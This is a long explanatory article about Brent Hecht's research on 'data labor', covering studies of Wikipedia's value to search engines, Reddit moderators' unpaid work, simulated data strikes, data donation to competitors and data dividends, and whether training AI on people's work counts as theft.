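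Grounding is a sensible place to start on the problem in the "doom loop" document. Publishers lose readers when Copilot answers a question, so paying them at that moment could replace some of the lost income and keep new articles coming. Whether it replaces enough depends on the price, and people could easily disagree about how to measure "delivered value". A publisher might earn very little from a six-month investigation if few people ask Copilot about it. Microsoft is also in an awkward position because it runs the market and is a major buyer in it.

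The marketplace helps the people in Hecht's documents much less. He was writing about models already trained on "all their work", and a license for future grounding does not pay anyone for that. Someone who spent years answering programming questions on a forum has nothing to sell in a marketplace for premium content, and a reporter whose employer joins it may not get a share of the money.

No published account links the marketplace to Hecht. His phrase about distributing value down the supply chain resembles Microsoft's promise of a "direct value exchange", which hints at his influence, but anyone designing a payment scheme would use similar language. Microsoft had other good reasons to start the marketplace by 2026. It needed fresh articles for Copilot, publishers could block its crawlers, and the Times had been suing it for more than two years. Hecht may have helped persuade someone, but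 these reasons would have been enough without him.

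## What had his research found about companies' dependence on people's data?

Two years before he joined Microsoft, Hecht was measuring how much technology companies rely on unpaid contributors. He and his co-authors mostly studied Wikipedia because companies rarely let outsiders examine their data, whereas anyone can count the Wikipedia links on a page of search results, or hide them and see how people respond. The studies make a strong case that search engines and online communities benefit greatly from volunteers' work, but they are much less reliable as estimates of its monetary value.

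### Google with Wikipedia hidden

In *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (2017), McMahon, Johnson and Hecht tested how well Google works without content from Wikipedia. They recruited 22 people at a university, most of them students of science, engineering or medicine, and installed an extension in each person's browser. The participants knew that it recorded their searches but not that it also changed the results. In randomly chosen sessions, the extension hid every link to Wikipedia and every box of facts or summaries that might have come from there. In other sessions, it hid only the boxes or changed nothing. After two to three weeks, none of them had worked out what the extension was doing.

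The researchers judged the results by click-through rate, here the percentage of results pages on which the person clicked at least one link. The rate was 26.1% with Wikipedia links visible and 14.0% with them hidden. They compared this drop with an earlier experiment, in which a deliberately worse ranking of results lowered the rate by only 1%. The comparison somewhat overstates Wikipedia's importance, because a bad ranking may leave the useful link further down the page, while the extension removed it.

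With so few participants, a handful of people's habits could also have affected the figures. When the researchers allowed for differences between individuals, hiding the links cut the odds of a click by about a third, compared with more than half in the simpler analysis. The adjusted result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). Google probably was worse without Wikipedia, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop also applied only to searches that would have returned Wikipedia links. About 28% of searches in the experiment returned Wikipedia content of any kind.

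The experiment measured the effect of a sudden loss of Wikipedia links. The extension left a gap where the link had been, but if Wikipedia closed for good, other reference sites would presumably move up to fill it. But Google also used Wikipedia in less visible ways that the extension could not undo, for instance to help rank other websites, so the authors regarded their estimate as a minimum.

### When the search engine answers the question itself

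Wikipedia also depended on Google for visitors. Of the 298 visits to its pages that the extension recorded, 84.5% came through Google. Wikipedia needs those visitors because its editors and donors usually start out as readers.

McMahon and colleagues ran a second experiment on the knowledge panel, the box in which Google summarizes a topic, often in Wikipedia's own words. They paid 224 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look up answers to questions. When the Wikipedia-based boxes were visible, 11.1% of the relevant searches led to a visit to Wikipedia, compared with 20.5% when the extension hid them. The difference was statistically significant even after the researchers adjusted for individual habits. When the boxes were visible, 52% of participants also said they had found the information on Google, compared with 9% when the boxes were hidden.

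Hecht and his co-authors warned that Wikipedia could enter a "death spiral" in which it lost edits and donations. The Microsoft document describes a similar "doom loop" in which a newspaper loses subscriptions and advertising. The similarity slightly strengthens the case that Hecht wrote that document, but he and his co-authors had taken the idea from others. People at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, had raised it by 2015.

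Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) have since measured a similar effect on a far larger scale in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. In May 2024, Google began showing users in the United States AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary links. It did not turn the feature on by default in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers compared search traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German, then in French. Search visits to the English versions fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

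The 5% fall is much smaller than the fall in the 2017 experiment and the even larger falls of 83% to 94% in the accounts of Microsoft's click-through data. The figures are compatible because Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's average includes many people who never saw a summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

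The later steps of the spiral are harder to confirm. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2025 study that found Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after the chatbot's launch, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. They also cite research on Reddit, where commenting increased after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit unusually often and so send people there.

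### How often volunteers' work appears

Hiding links shows how much they matter when they appear, but not how often they appear. Vincent, Johnson and colleagues, including Hecht, studied their frequency in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (2019). In January 2018 they used a program to run six types of Google search, with 10 to 20 searches of each type, as if from 40 counties across the United States, and recorded where Wikipedia appeared on the first page of results.

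| Type of search | First pages with a Wikipedia link | Pages with Wikipedia in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics | 90% | 51% |
| Trending | 81% | 50% |
| Most popular | 77% | 28% |
| Medical | 45% | 15% |
| Insurance | 29% | 8% |
| Loans | 25% | 0% |

Wikipedia appeared more often than any other website overall, but least often in the searches the researchers chose as the most lucrative for Google. Advertisers were bidding up to $514 for one click on an insurance search. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much of Google's income depends on Wikipedia. Wikipedia may keep people coming back to Google for everything, including insurance, but the researchers did not test that.

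They had expected to find other volunteer work as well. Links to Twitter appeared on 30% of pages on average, but 95% of the 345 different social media results they examined were professional material, mostly from official company accounts. Apart from Wikipedia, the results contained hardly any writing by ordinary people. By contrast, developers train language models on huge numbers of forum posts and personal pages that a search engine would rarely place on its first page.

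Vincent and colleagues called Wikipedia editing "data labor", meaning activity that produces data valuable to a company, whether or not the person is paid or knows the data is being used. They asked whether the editors were "some of the most important and underpaid employees of search companies", though they acknowledged that most editors also benefit from using Google. But Hecht was already treating online contributions as work years before the phrase "theft of labor" appeared in a Microsoft document.

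Hecht had joined Microsoft by the time of the next audit, which included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) ran 432 searches on Google, Bing and the privacy-focused engine DuckDuckGo, using simulated desktop computers and phones. On desktops, Bing showed Wikipedia links for 80% of the most common searches and 72% of trending ones. Google's figures were similar, at 83% and 67%. The share for medical searches varied much more between engines, from 16% on Google to 54% on DuckDuckGo.

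The high figures for common searches overstate Wikipedia's usefulness. The most common searches were for "facebook" and "youtube", and people who type those words usually want the site itself, not an encyclopedia article about it. Wikipedia was also far less prominent on phones. For common searches on Google, a Wikipedia link was visible without scrolling on 80% of desktop pages but only 2% of phone pages. On Bing, the figures were 76% and 26%.

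Vincent and Hecht wrote that Wikipedia could be seen as giving search engines a "subsidy" of free labor, but that the engines' use of it was legal and, as long as they credited Wikipedia, consistent with its goals. So Hecht did not regard all unpaid use of people's work as theft. Wikipedia's editors had agreed to let others reuse their text, and search engines sent readers to Wikipedia in return. His later Microsoft documents were about people who mostly had never intended their work to be used for AI training. Microsoft lists the paper on its own research site, so his interest in the subject was no secret at the company.

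### From links to dollars

Counting links does not show what they are worth. Vincent, Johnson and Hecht (2018), in *Examining Wikipedia With a Broader Lens*, tried to estimate Wikipedia's value to Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Users of both sites often post links to Wikipedia. The researchers took a sample of about a million posts from each site and imagined three versions of a world without Wikipedia:

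- The posts that link to Wikipedia would never have existed.
- The same posts would have existed, but without a link.
- Their authors would have linked to some other website.

On Reddit, posts with a Wikipedia link had an average score (votes for minus votes against) of 151, compared with 31 for other posts. If the posts would not have existed without Wikipedia, it deserves credit for all 151 points. If they would have existed with no link, or with a link to another site, the researchers had to separate the link's effect from that of the rest of the post, since people who cite Wikipedia may also write longer or better posts. They calculated how likely each post was to contain a Wikipedia link, given features such as its length, timing and author's reputation, and then compared posts with similar likelihoods. They credited Wikipedia with 141 points if the post would have had no link, and 108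 if it would have linked elsewhere.

They then estimated how much advertising income this attention was worth. For Stack Overflow, they estimated that Wikipedia links had brought between 64 million and 234 million page views over about nine years. They assumed that each view showed two advertisements worth $0.00466 each and that a quarter of visitors blocked them, which gives about $1.6 million in the highest case. For Reddit, they estimated between $114,500 and $124,200 for 2016 alone, using scores in place of page views, which Reddit did not publish.

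The authors called their combined total of about $1.7 million conservative. Their assumptions about advertising were cautious, but the total uses the high estimates for both sites. The low estimates add up to less than $600,000. They also admitted that their method could reduce the influence of other differences between posts but not eliminate it. For example, a careful writer who explains things well might attract votes and also happen to cite Wikipedia.

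The two sites gave Wikipedia little in return. Reddit posts led to about one extra edit for every two links, and the researchers found no significant increase in new editors from either site. Many users copied or summarized the relevant part of the article in their posts, so readers had little reason to click the link.

Other researchers have reached much larger sums by measuring something different. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) estimates that other websites would have to pay $7 million to $13 million a month for search advertising to replace the visitors that English Wikipedia sends them. That figure covers traffic to a large part of the web, whereas Vincent, Johnson and Hecht estimated the extra advertising income of two sites. Those two sites are also a small part of the web, across which *Web2Wiki*, by Veselovsky, Piccardi and colleagues, found more than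 90 million links to Wikipedia.

### What Reddit's moderators would cost

Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) later valued the work of Reddit's unpaid moderators by the time it took, in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*. Reddit relies on these moderators to approve or remove posts, ban abusive users and set each forum's rules. The researchers obtained the private activity logs of 126 forums, some by asking the moderators directly. The logs covered more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people.

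The logs recorded when each action ended but not how long it took. If a moderator completed two actions within 60 seconds of each other, the researchers counted the time between them as the length of the later one. For an isolated action, they used that moderator's typical time for the same kind of task. They then built a statistical model linking moderation time to public information, such as how often a person posted official comments as a moderator, and applied it to all 21,522 moderators they had identified as active on Reddit. The estimated total was 466 hours of work a day in 2020. A second method, used as a check, gave a range of 359 to 611 hours.

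To put a price on those hours, they looked up what freelancers charged for similar work on Upwork, an online marketplace. The median rate among 31 moderators based in the United States was $20 an hour. The calculation is then simple:

- 466 hours × 365 days = 170,090 hours a year
- 170,090 hours × $20 = about $3.4 million
- $3.4 million ÷ $120 million of revenue = 2.8%

The estimate depends heavily on the wage. At the median rate for freelancers in the Philippines, $6 an hour, the same work would cost $1.0 million, or 0.8% of revenue. At the average American rate of $26, it would cost $4.4 million, or 3.7%. The revenue figure is from 2019 and the hours are from 2020, so if Reddit's revenue grew in between, the true share was lower.

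Li and colleagues presented the hours as a minimum. The logs left out time moderators spent answering messages, discussing difficult cases or writing moderation software, and the estimate did not cover private forums. Even so, the sum is surprisingly small for a company of Reddit's size. The recorded work would fill about 58 eight-hour shifts a day.

This is a replacement cost, the price of hiring other people for the same hours. It does not measure how much Reddit depends on its moderators. If they all stopped at once, spam and abuse could drive away users and advertisers, and the company might lose far more than 2.8% of its revenue. Hired staff would also know less about each community. The researchers wrote that nobody outside the company could easily tell how much advertising income a moderator brings in by removing a harmful post.

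The $3.4 million figure also doesn't show what Reddit owes anyone. Divided equally, it comes to about $158 a year for each active moderator, but the work is very unevenly distributed. In the sample, the busiest 10% did 68% of it. The median moderator spent 10 seconds a day, or about an hour a year, which would earn $20. Many moderators may also be content to work without pay because they like running a community in their own way. Whether they have a claim on the company depends on what they agreed to and what they receive in return. The researchers only wanted to give moderators a figure to cite when they asked Reddit for better tools or more say.

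### From search engines to language models

In the same paper, Li and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-3, an earlier language model, depended on text from Wikipedia editors and Reddit users. They added that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was built on code people had published on GitHub. Microsoft owns GitHub, so by 2022 Hecht had publicly connected volunteers' work with one of his employer's AI products.

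Two years later, Hecht and three co-authors published a paper mainly about language models. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (Precel, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) examined whose writing goes into common training datasets. It used American Jews as a case study, partly because governments have a long history of seizing Jewish property. Using methods from research on Jewish populations, the researchers estimated that writing by American Jews was over-represented by a factor of about 2 to 6.5. They stressed that they knew of no evidence that developers had intended this. Their estimate shows who may be most exposed to the effects of training, but not how much worse a model would be without their writing.

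Parts of the paper closely resemble Hecht's internal documents. Precel and colleagues wrote that, with few exceptions, developers had trained models without getting creators' consent or compensating them. They also referred to the "alleged theft of intellectual property". They distinguished the harm of having one's work taken from the harm of losing future work to a model that learned from it. The paper mentions The New York Times's lawsuit, so Precel and colleagues were still working on it after the newspaper sued in late December 2023. This makes it a little more plausible that the Microsoft documents date from around 2023, though Hecht could have held the same views for years.

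More recent evidence on what models need is mostly about the data developers train them on. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the text used for the main stage of training as "essentially the whole web or at least a massive portion of it". It also notes that companies selling proprietary models disclose the least about their data. A few projects release everything, including OLMo, whose developers published the full dataset for its first versions.

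Edited and factual writing is prominent in the training datasets that outsiders can examine. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites analyses of C4, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, which found that its English text draws heavily on Wikipedia, patents and American news, including The New York Times. That supports the publishers' argument that their articles matter more to developers than an average web page does. But making up a large share of a dataset doesn't prove that a source has a large effect on the model, especially since many datasets contain many duplicates.

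Developers' own choices are better evidence. According to *Small edits, large models* (2026), every known recipe for the main training stage gives Wikipedia extra weight, so the model learns more from it than its length alone would justify. Developers would have little reason to do this if any other text worked as well. The paper also reports an experiment in which 125 Wikipedia edits about animal welfare had measurable effects on models. The authors estimate that the effects would be two to five times weaker in the largest commercial models but still meaningful. This estimate is an extrapolation, and the experiment shows only that a few volunteers can influence a model, not that the model would fail without them.

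One could test dependence directly by training the same model twice, with and without a given body of work, and comparing the results. For a single newspaper or forum, the difference might be small, because other sources cover many of the same facts. Without any human writing, developers would have had nothing to build a language model from. They can now train models partly on text that other models generate, but those models learned from people too. A company can therefore depend completely on its contributors as a group and still hardly notice if any one of them leaves.

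## What did his research say people could do about it?

If a company hardly notices when one contributor leaves, people who want something from it have to act together. Between 2019 and 2023, Hecht and his co-authors examined several ways to do this, such as deleting data, giving it to a competitor and claiming a share of the profits. They tested most of these in computer simulations, on systems much simpler than ChatGPT.

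### A strike against a film recommender

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated protests against a recommender system, the kind of program that suggests films on Netflix. It predicts what each person will like from that person's past ratings and everyone else's. The researchers compared boycotts, in which people delete their accounts and leave, with data strikes, in which people delete their accounts but go on using the service as guests. In a data strike, the company keeps the strikers as customers but has to retrain the system without their ratings. Because the system has no record of their tastes, it shows them films in order of average rating.

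The ratings came from MovieLens, whose data researchers have used for decades. One dataset had 1 million ratings by 6,040 people, and the other had 20 million by about 138,000. To score the system, the researchers hid some of each person's ratings and had the system rank the hidden films. If someone had given at least four stars to six of ten hidden films, the system earned a point for each of those six that it placed in its top six. The score is the percentage of possible points it earned.

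With everyone's data, the system scored 77.4% on the smaller dataset. A strike by 30% of users lowered the score to 76.7%, and a boycott by 30% lowered it to 53.9%, because users who have left add nothing to the score. By this measure, a data strike appears to have almost no effect.

Vincent and colleagues argued that the strike was more powerful than it looked. Ranking films by average rating, with no personal data, scored only 1.4 points less than the full system. The strike removed 0.7 of those points, or half the benefit of personalization. A strike by 37.5% of users set the system back to the level of a method from 1999. This is a reasonable way to measure the damage, but the cost to a company depends on how much it earns from personalization. The researchers cited an estimate of $1 billion for Netflix, which gives a sense of the stakes but can't be used to price half a point at MovieLens.

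Strikes were weaker on the larger dataset, where a strike by 30% of users removed 37% of the benefit. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, who saw the generic list. Everyone else lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% on the smaller dataset. With 20 million ratings, the system usually still had data from other people with similar tastes.

Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reported that the researchers had a plan to "torpedo" Netflix's recommendations if 30% of its users, about 55 million people, joined in. That applies a percentage from a study of at most 138,000 people to a company with more than a thousand times as many customers, although the study had found that strikes get weaker as the data grows. Thirty percent is also an optimistic turnout, because the researchers based it on surveys in which 28% to 35% of consumers had ever boycotted or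 favored a product for political reasons. Getting that many people to act against one company at the same time would be much harder.

A strike by a smaller group could affect people like its members more than it affected others. When half the women in the dataset went on strike, the score for the remaining women fell by 0.38%, about four times the fall for men. For strikes by horror fans and by people under 18, the ratios were about seven and nine. A strike by horror fans could therefore help a rival site attract other horror fans. But it would also worsen recommendations for the people most like the strikers, which might put some horror fans off joining. The effects were also small and uneven. When half the artists went on strike, recommendations for the other artists improved slightly.

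### Deleting old data and withholding new data

The simulated strikers deleted everything they had contributed. Most people who stop rating films or switch to private browsing only withhold new data, and the company keeps what it already has. Vincent and colleagues left this kind of strike, which takes effect over time, to future research. A film recommender would presumably get worse gradually, starting with new releases that few people had rated.

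In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) explained that anyone can withhold data without help from the law, but to have it deleted, people need a legal right such as those in the European Union's data protection regulation and California's privacy act. The company must also retrain its models, or it can erase the records but keep using the parameters it derived from them, which they called "data laundering". They found one encouraging precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. But ordinary users who ask for deletion don't have a regulator's power to force a company to do this.

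People also often forget about their old data. Vincent and colleagues cited a study of people who quit the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their information. An organizer who counted everyone who had stopped using a service would greatly overestimate how many had deleted their data.

### Giving data to a competitor

Small strikes do little because of diminishing returns, which means that each additional piece of data improves a system less than the one before. Suppose a recommender's score rises by 10 points whenever the number of people supplying data grows tenfold. A company with 10,000 users scores 40, one with 100,000 scores 50, and one with 1 million scores 60. Now 100,000 of the largest company's users decide to protest:

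- If they delete their data, the company still has 900,000 users' data and scores 59.5. It has lost half a point.
- If they give copies to the company with 10,000 users, that company now has data from 110,000 people. Its score rises from 40 to 50.4.

The same people help the small company about 20 times as much as they hurt the large one. They don't have to delete anything or stop using the large company's service, because two companies can use the same data.

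In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) tested this idea with two imaginary firms, Large Co. and Small Co. "Conscious data contribution" is their term for deliberately giving data to a company one prefers. They used four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which images people would interact with on Pinterest, recognizing what pictures show, and detecting abusive comments. For each task, they measured how far contributed data moved Small Co. from the performance of a system with very little data towards that of Large Co. If the low-data system is right 50% of the time, Large Co. 100% and Small Co. 70%, Small Co. has closed 40% of the gap.

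| Task | Participation needed to close 50% of the gap | To close 80% | To close 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest images | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Picture recognition | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Abusive comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The researchers tested no participation rates between 1% and 5%, so fewer than 5% of users might be enough to close half the gap. Adding a data strike made little difference. When 30% of users gave their data to Small Co. and also deleted it from Large Co., the deletions closed at most another 5% of the gap.

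Closing most of the gap mattered less in the comment task because the gap was small. Even the low-data system scored about 0.9, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The picture and comment datasets did not identify who had supplied each item, so Vincent and Hecht drew random items instead of random people. A real group of protesters would probably have more in common than a random sample, so its data might cover some subjects well and others badly.

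Small Co. would also find it hard to win over people who had not donated. Film and Pinterest recommendations depend on each user's own history, and Small Co. would have none for newcomers. When the researchers tested Small Co. on people from the whole population, its results improved only in proportion to the share who had contributed. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues added that a small company with good technology could still fail because it lacked money or because customers found switching inconvenient. Conscious data contribution is a promising way to help a competitor, but it pressures the large company only if that competitor can take customers away.

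### Choosing a method

"Data leverage" is the researchers' term for the power people have over a company because its technology depends on their data. Vincent and colleagues described three ways to use it, which they called levers: data strikes, conscious data contribution and deliberately supplying misleading data. They rated the last as the hardest to take part in and the most open to legal and ethical objections.

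The researchers judged each lever by how hard it is to join, what legal and ethical problems it raises, and how much it could achieve. They rated strikes moderately hard to join, since strikers often make the service worse for themselves. Contributing data to a competitor was the easiest, but it can help a company build something harmful, and it can reveal information about other people. Someone who donates genetic data, for example, also discloses facts about relatives. The researchers rated the potential impact of all three levers as moderate, so the best choice depends on the target and on how many people will join.

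Stevie Chancellor, one of the co-authors, sounded more confident in public. She said in the University of Minnesota's *New research introduces the concept of ‘data leverage’* that the research had found it "actually quite easy for people to strike". That is true of switching on a tracking blocker, but she and her co-authors also discussed people who tried to leave social media and described relapse and withdrawal, as if they were giving up an addiction.

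The framework works least well for shared material such as Wikipedia. Vincent and colleagues thought a strike there would very probably do more harm than good, because it would deprive readers worldwide to hurt a few companies. Adding to Wikipedia helps small companies as well as large ones, but only rich companies can afford to train the largest models, such as GPT-3, on it. Contributing data, their best method for helping small competitors, could therefore mostly benefit the companies that people wanted to pressure.

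### Who would gain from a data dividend

Unlike strikes and gifts, a data dividend would pay people directly, by giving them a share of the profits from technology built with their data. By 2019 the governor of California had proposed one. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) examined who would get the money. A dividend's planners have to decide who pays, who runs the scheme, which products and years it covers, and whether the money goes to individuals or to public projects such as schools. If it goes to individuals, the planners also need a way to value each person's data.

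Many supporters wanted to pay people according to how much their data improved the system. In principle, one could remove a piece of data, retrain the system and see how much worse it gets. Repeating this for every item would take too much computing, so Vincent and colleagues used a mathematical shortcut, called an influence function, to estimate the result without retraining. Some data makes a system worse and so has a negative value. The researchers tried four rules for turning all the values into payments that are never below zero.

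The table shows how the rules would divide $120 among three imaginary people. Ana's data improved the system by 3 units, Ben's improved it by 1, and Cleo's made it worse by 2.

| Rule | How it works | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Raise all values equally until the lowest is zero, then pay in proportion | $75 | $45 | $0 |
| Clipping | Count negative values as zero, then pay in proportion | $90 | $30 | $0 |
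| Absolute value | Ignore minus signs, then apply the shift rule | $80 | $0 | $40 |
| Two bands | Pay those at or above the median twice as much as those below | $48 | $48 | $24 |

Paying Cleo more than Ben can make sense because data that makes a system worse can reveal a fault its developer would want to know about. The researchers' example was a handwritten 7 with a bar through it, which may confuse a program that has mostly seen 7s without one.

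Vincent and colleagues applied the rules to ten datasets, including loan applications, medical records and product reviews. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 100 if one person gets everything. Incomes in the United States scored 39.1. Where each person had contributed one item, the shift rule produced very equal payments, because most items had about the same tiny effect. The clipping and absolute value rules sometimes produced scores around 80. In one dataset, a few people received 25 to 50 times the average payment.

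Each reviewer could contribute many items, and the most prolific reviewers received much of the money even under the shift rule. A flat fee per review gave nearly the same result. But when the researchers added up the helpful and harmful effects of each person's reviews before applying the shift rule, inequality almost vanished, with a Gini index of at most 1.6. So a technical choice that few people would notice could decide whether a dividend made incomes more or less equal.

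Some rules also favored particular groups. In a dataset used to predict incomes, the absolute value rule paid the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In a German credit dataset, it paid people under 40 1.5 times as much as older people. Both datasets contain facts about people, such as their age and occupation, and nothing they wrote or made, so the gaps are little evidence of whether women who write for a living would receive less than men. The problem of prolific contributors is more likely to apply to what people write or make, since a few people do most of the work on many sites, as Hecht and his colleagues later found among Reddit's moderators.

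A scheme that paid everyone the same, or spent the money on public projects, would avoid these calculations, but it would not reward people according to what they had contributed. The researchers did not choose between these aims, but they warned that planners should simulate any scheme before paying out money.

### A news article, a forum answer and a click

Hecht and his co-authors had used the term "data labor" for years before they tried to define it precisely. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) proposed defining it as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". The examples range from labeling pictures for an AI company to clicking on a search result. By this definition, almost everyone who uses the internet does data labor. That makes the term useful for describing how companies get their data, but not for deciding whether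 they owe anyone wages.

Li and colleagues also proposed six dimensions along which data labor varies, because different kinds need different remedies. The table applies these dimensions to three examples. They discussed many of these cases, and the other entries follow from their definitions.

| Dimension | News article | Forum answer | Click on a search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility: does the person know that a company is capturing it? | Usually | Usually | Often not |
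| End-use awareness: does the person know how companies use it? | Often not, for AI training | Often not, for AI training | Partly |
| Collaboration: do people produce it together? | Often, with editors | Yes, with other users | No |
| Openness: can outsiders get it? | Usually, unless a paywall works | Usually | No |
| Replaceability: could many others supply it? | Not if it is original reporting | Depends on the expertise | Yes |
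| Livelihood overlap: is it part of the person's job? | Yes | Rarely | No |

A search company keeps its record of clicks private, so users can deprive it of data by deleting or withholding their clicks. But anyone can supply clicks, so a strike would need an enormous number of people. Forum users are easier to organize because they already talk to one another. In 2015, for example, many dissatisfied Reddit users moved to rival sites. Old forum answers stay public, though, and companies can keep copies even after a forum deletes the originals.

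Journalists have the most to lose because they make their living from their work. Labor law offers them little help because it mostly concerns employers, and a reporter whose article ends up in a training dataset works for the newspaper, not OpenAI. Li and colleagues pointed out that AI companies can collect the results of people's work without employing them.

The authors wanted companies to disclose how they use data, so that contributors can decide whether to continue. They acknowledged that this could lead some volunteers to stop contributing to Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia, which would hurt everyone who relies on it. Wikidata contributors had told researchers that they would be less motivated if companies mainly used their work for profit.

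### From recommenders to language models

The results on data strikes don't carry over well to language models. In the larger film dataset, most of the damage was to the strikers' own recommendations, which got worse when the system lost their histories. But a language model can answer a question about chemistry without having seen anything the user wrote before. That leaves the effect on everyone else, which was only 4.2% of the benefit of personalization when 30% of users went on strike. Language models are also trained on far more data than any MovieLens dataset contains.

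Timing is an even bigger obstacle. The simulated recommender was retrained without the strikers' data, but AI companies have already copied much of the web and trained models on it. Deleting ten years of forum answers today does not remove them from those copies or models. A legal right to erase personal data may not cover published work, and companies have little reason to retrain an expensive model because of a few requests.

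Withholding new work is more promising. A model can't learn about next month's election from old data, so newspapers that block AI companies' crawlers are withholding something those companies need. Like the horror fans in the simulation, publishers are a small group that supplies something others can't easily replace. They would have to act together, because a chatbot can get the same news from any publisher that doesn't take part. Experts in a narrow field might have similar power, but a hobbyist who writes about popular films would have almost none.

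Conscious data contribution has a different problem, which is that small AI companies can already get text on the open web, so donating it gives them no advantage. People would have to donate something private, such as an unpublished archive or their own conversations with a chatbot. The small company would also need enough money to train a competitive model. Vincent and Hecht chose tasks for which they could retrain models many times, and wrote that GPT-3 might be too expensive ever to study this way.

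Dividends are the only one of these remedies that could pay people for work companies have already used. But dividends based on individual merit would be especially unreliable for language models, which are neural networks. When Vincent and colleagues checked their shortcut against retraining, its estimates matched well for a simple statistical model, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). For a small neural network that classified pictures, the correlation was only 0.24. Agreement was better for the most influential items, and researchers may have improved such methods since. Still, an ordinary forum user could not have much confidence in a payment calculated this way. A flat payment or a fund for public projects would be easier to defend.

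Other researchers have since developed the idea of collective action through data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites Hecht's work on strikes and contributions and examines how people can influence a recommender by changing their own playlists. Its methods require little knowledge of the system and keep the playlists useful to their owners, which avoids one of the main drawbacks of a strike. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), which also builds on the leverage papers, examines collective action by two groups. This is closer to the situation in AI, where some artists want companies to stop using their work while some publishers would be content with payment.

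The 125 Wikipedia edits about animal welfare influenced a model's output, but making a company pay is harder. None of these studies shows a group of contributors using their data as leverage to win money from an AI developer.

### What Hecht had already said in print

By the summer of 2023, Hecht had published under his own name much of what he wrote inside Microsoft. *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), which summarizes the data labor paper for general readers, is the closest match. In it, he and his co-authors wrote that "hundreds of millions of people around the world" had "uncompensated side gigs" producing content for AI models, often for some of the world's richest companies, and that people who share content online "rarely know how their contribution will be used". In the internal document, Hecht wrote that almost nobody had intended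 their content for this use or been compensated for it.

His remark about distributing value "down the supply chain" also had a long public history. He had studied dividends in 2019, and the 2023 summary called on companies to share revenue from data fairly. As an example, Li and colleagues described the picture agency Shutterstock's plan to compensate artists, and suggested that people whose work companies had already used might get "back pay". But his internal claim that AI without such payments "necessarily threatens" creators' economic stability was stronger than the data labor paper, in which Li and colleagues had only noted that artists and programmers were worried about their future employment.

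In the same July 2023 summary, he and his co-authors described "waves of protests and strikes" by people whose work fuels AI as already happening. That makes it slightly more likely that his prediction about what people would "soon" think predates the summary.

The accusation of theft went further than these publications. They describe AI models as "extractive" and say that people supply "free labor" to technology companies. "Back pay" even implies an unpaid debt, but employers can owe back pay without having stolen anything, and the summary never calls the practice theft. Precel and colleagues came closer in 2024 when they wrote of "alleged theft of intellectual property", though "alleged" meant they weren't making the accusation themselves. The published work has no equivalent of the phrase Constantin quotes about the largest theft of labor "in human history". Hecht wrote all of these publications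 with other people, who may have preferred milder language.

Hecht's internal remark about making "a complete mockery" of fair use departed further from his research on remedies. Neither the summary nor the papers on strikes, leverage and dividends discuss whether fair use covers AI training. When Hecht and his co-authors wrote about law, they mostly asked for new rights to delete data, move it between companies and find out how companies use it. In 2021, he and Vincent described search engines' use of Wikipedia as legal.

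Microsoft's research website lists the strike study by Vincent and colleagues and the 2021 search engine audit. But the biographical note in the 2023 summary described Hecht only as an associate professor at Northwestern, although he had worked for Microsoft for four years.

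## Is AI training rightly called a theft of labor?

Hecht has not defended the word "theft" in print, but the fragments of his internal documents suggest an argument for it:

1. People's work produced the training data.
2. The data make the models valuable.
3. Those people neither agreed to this use nor received any pay for it.
4. The companies therefore took their labor.

### Testing the steps

Producing the training data took a great deal of work. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch. They assumed that the writers would produce 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and would earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They noted that their own paper would have taken about two hours at that speed, but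 took much longer. Even with these assumptions, the estimate was more than $10 billion for many recent models, and it exceeded the cost of training for all 64 models they examined.

The data also clearly make the models valuable, since developers could not have built language models without human writing.

The claim about consent and pay was close to true in 2023. Hecht's "hoovering up" document dates from that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war* (Parekh, 2026). More publishers and platforms have since sold licenses to AI companies, but the money goes to whoever controls the material. Reddit has such a deal, for example, but Kandpal and Raffel knew of no payment to the people who wrote the text that developers scraped from the web.

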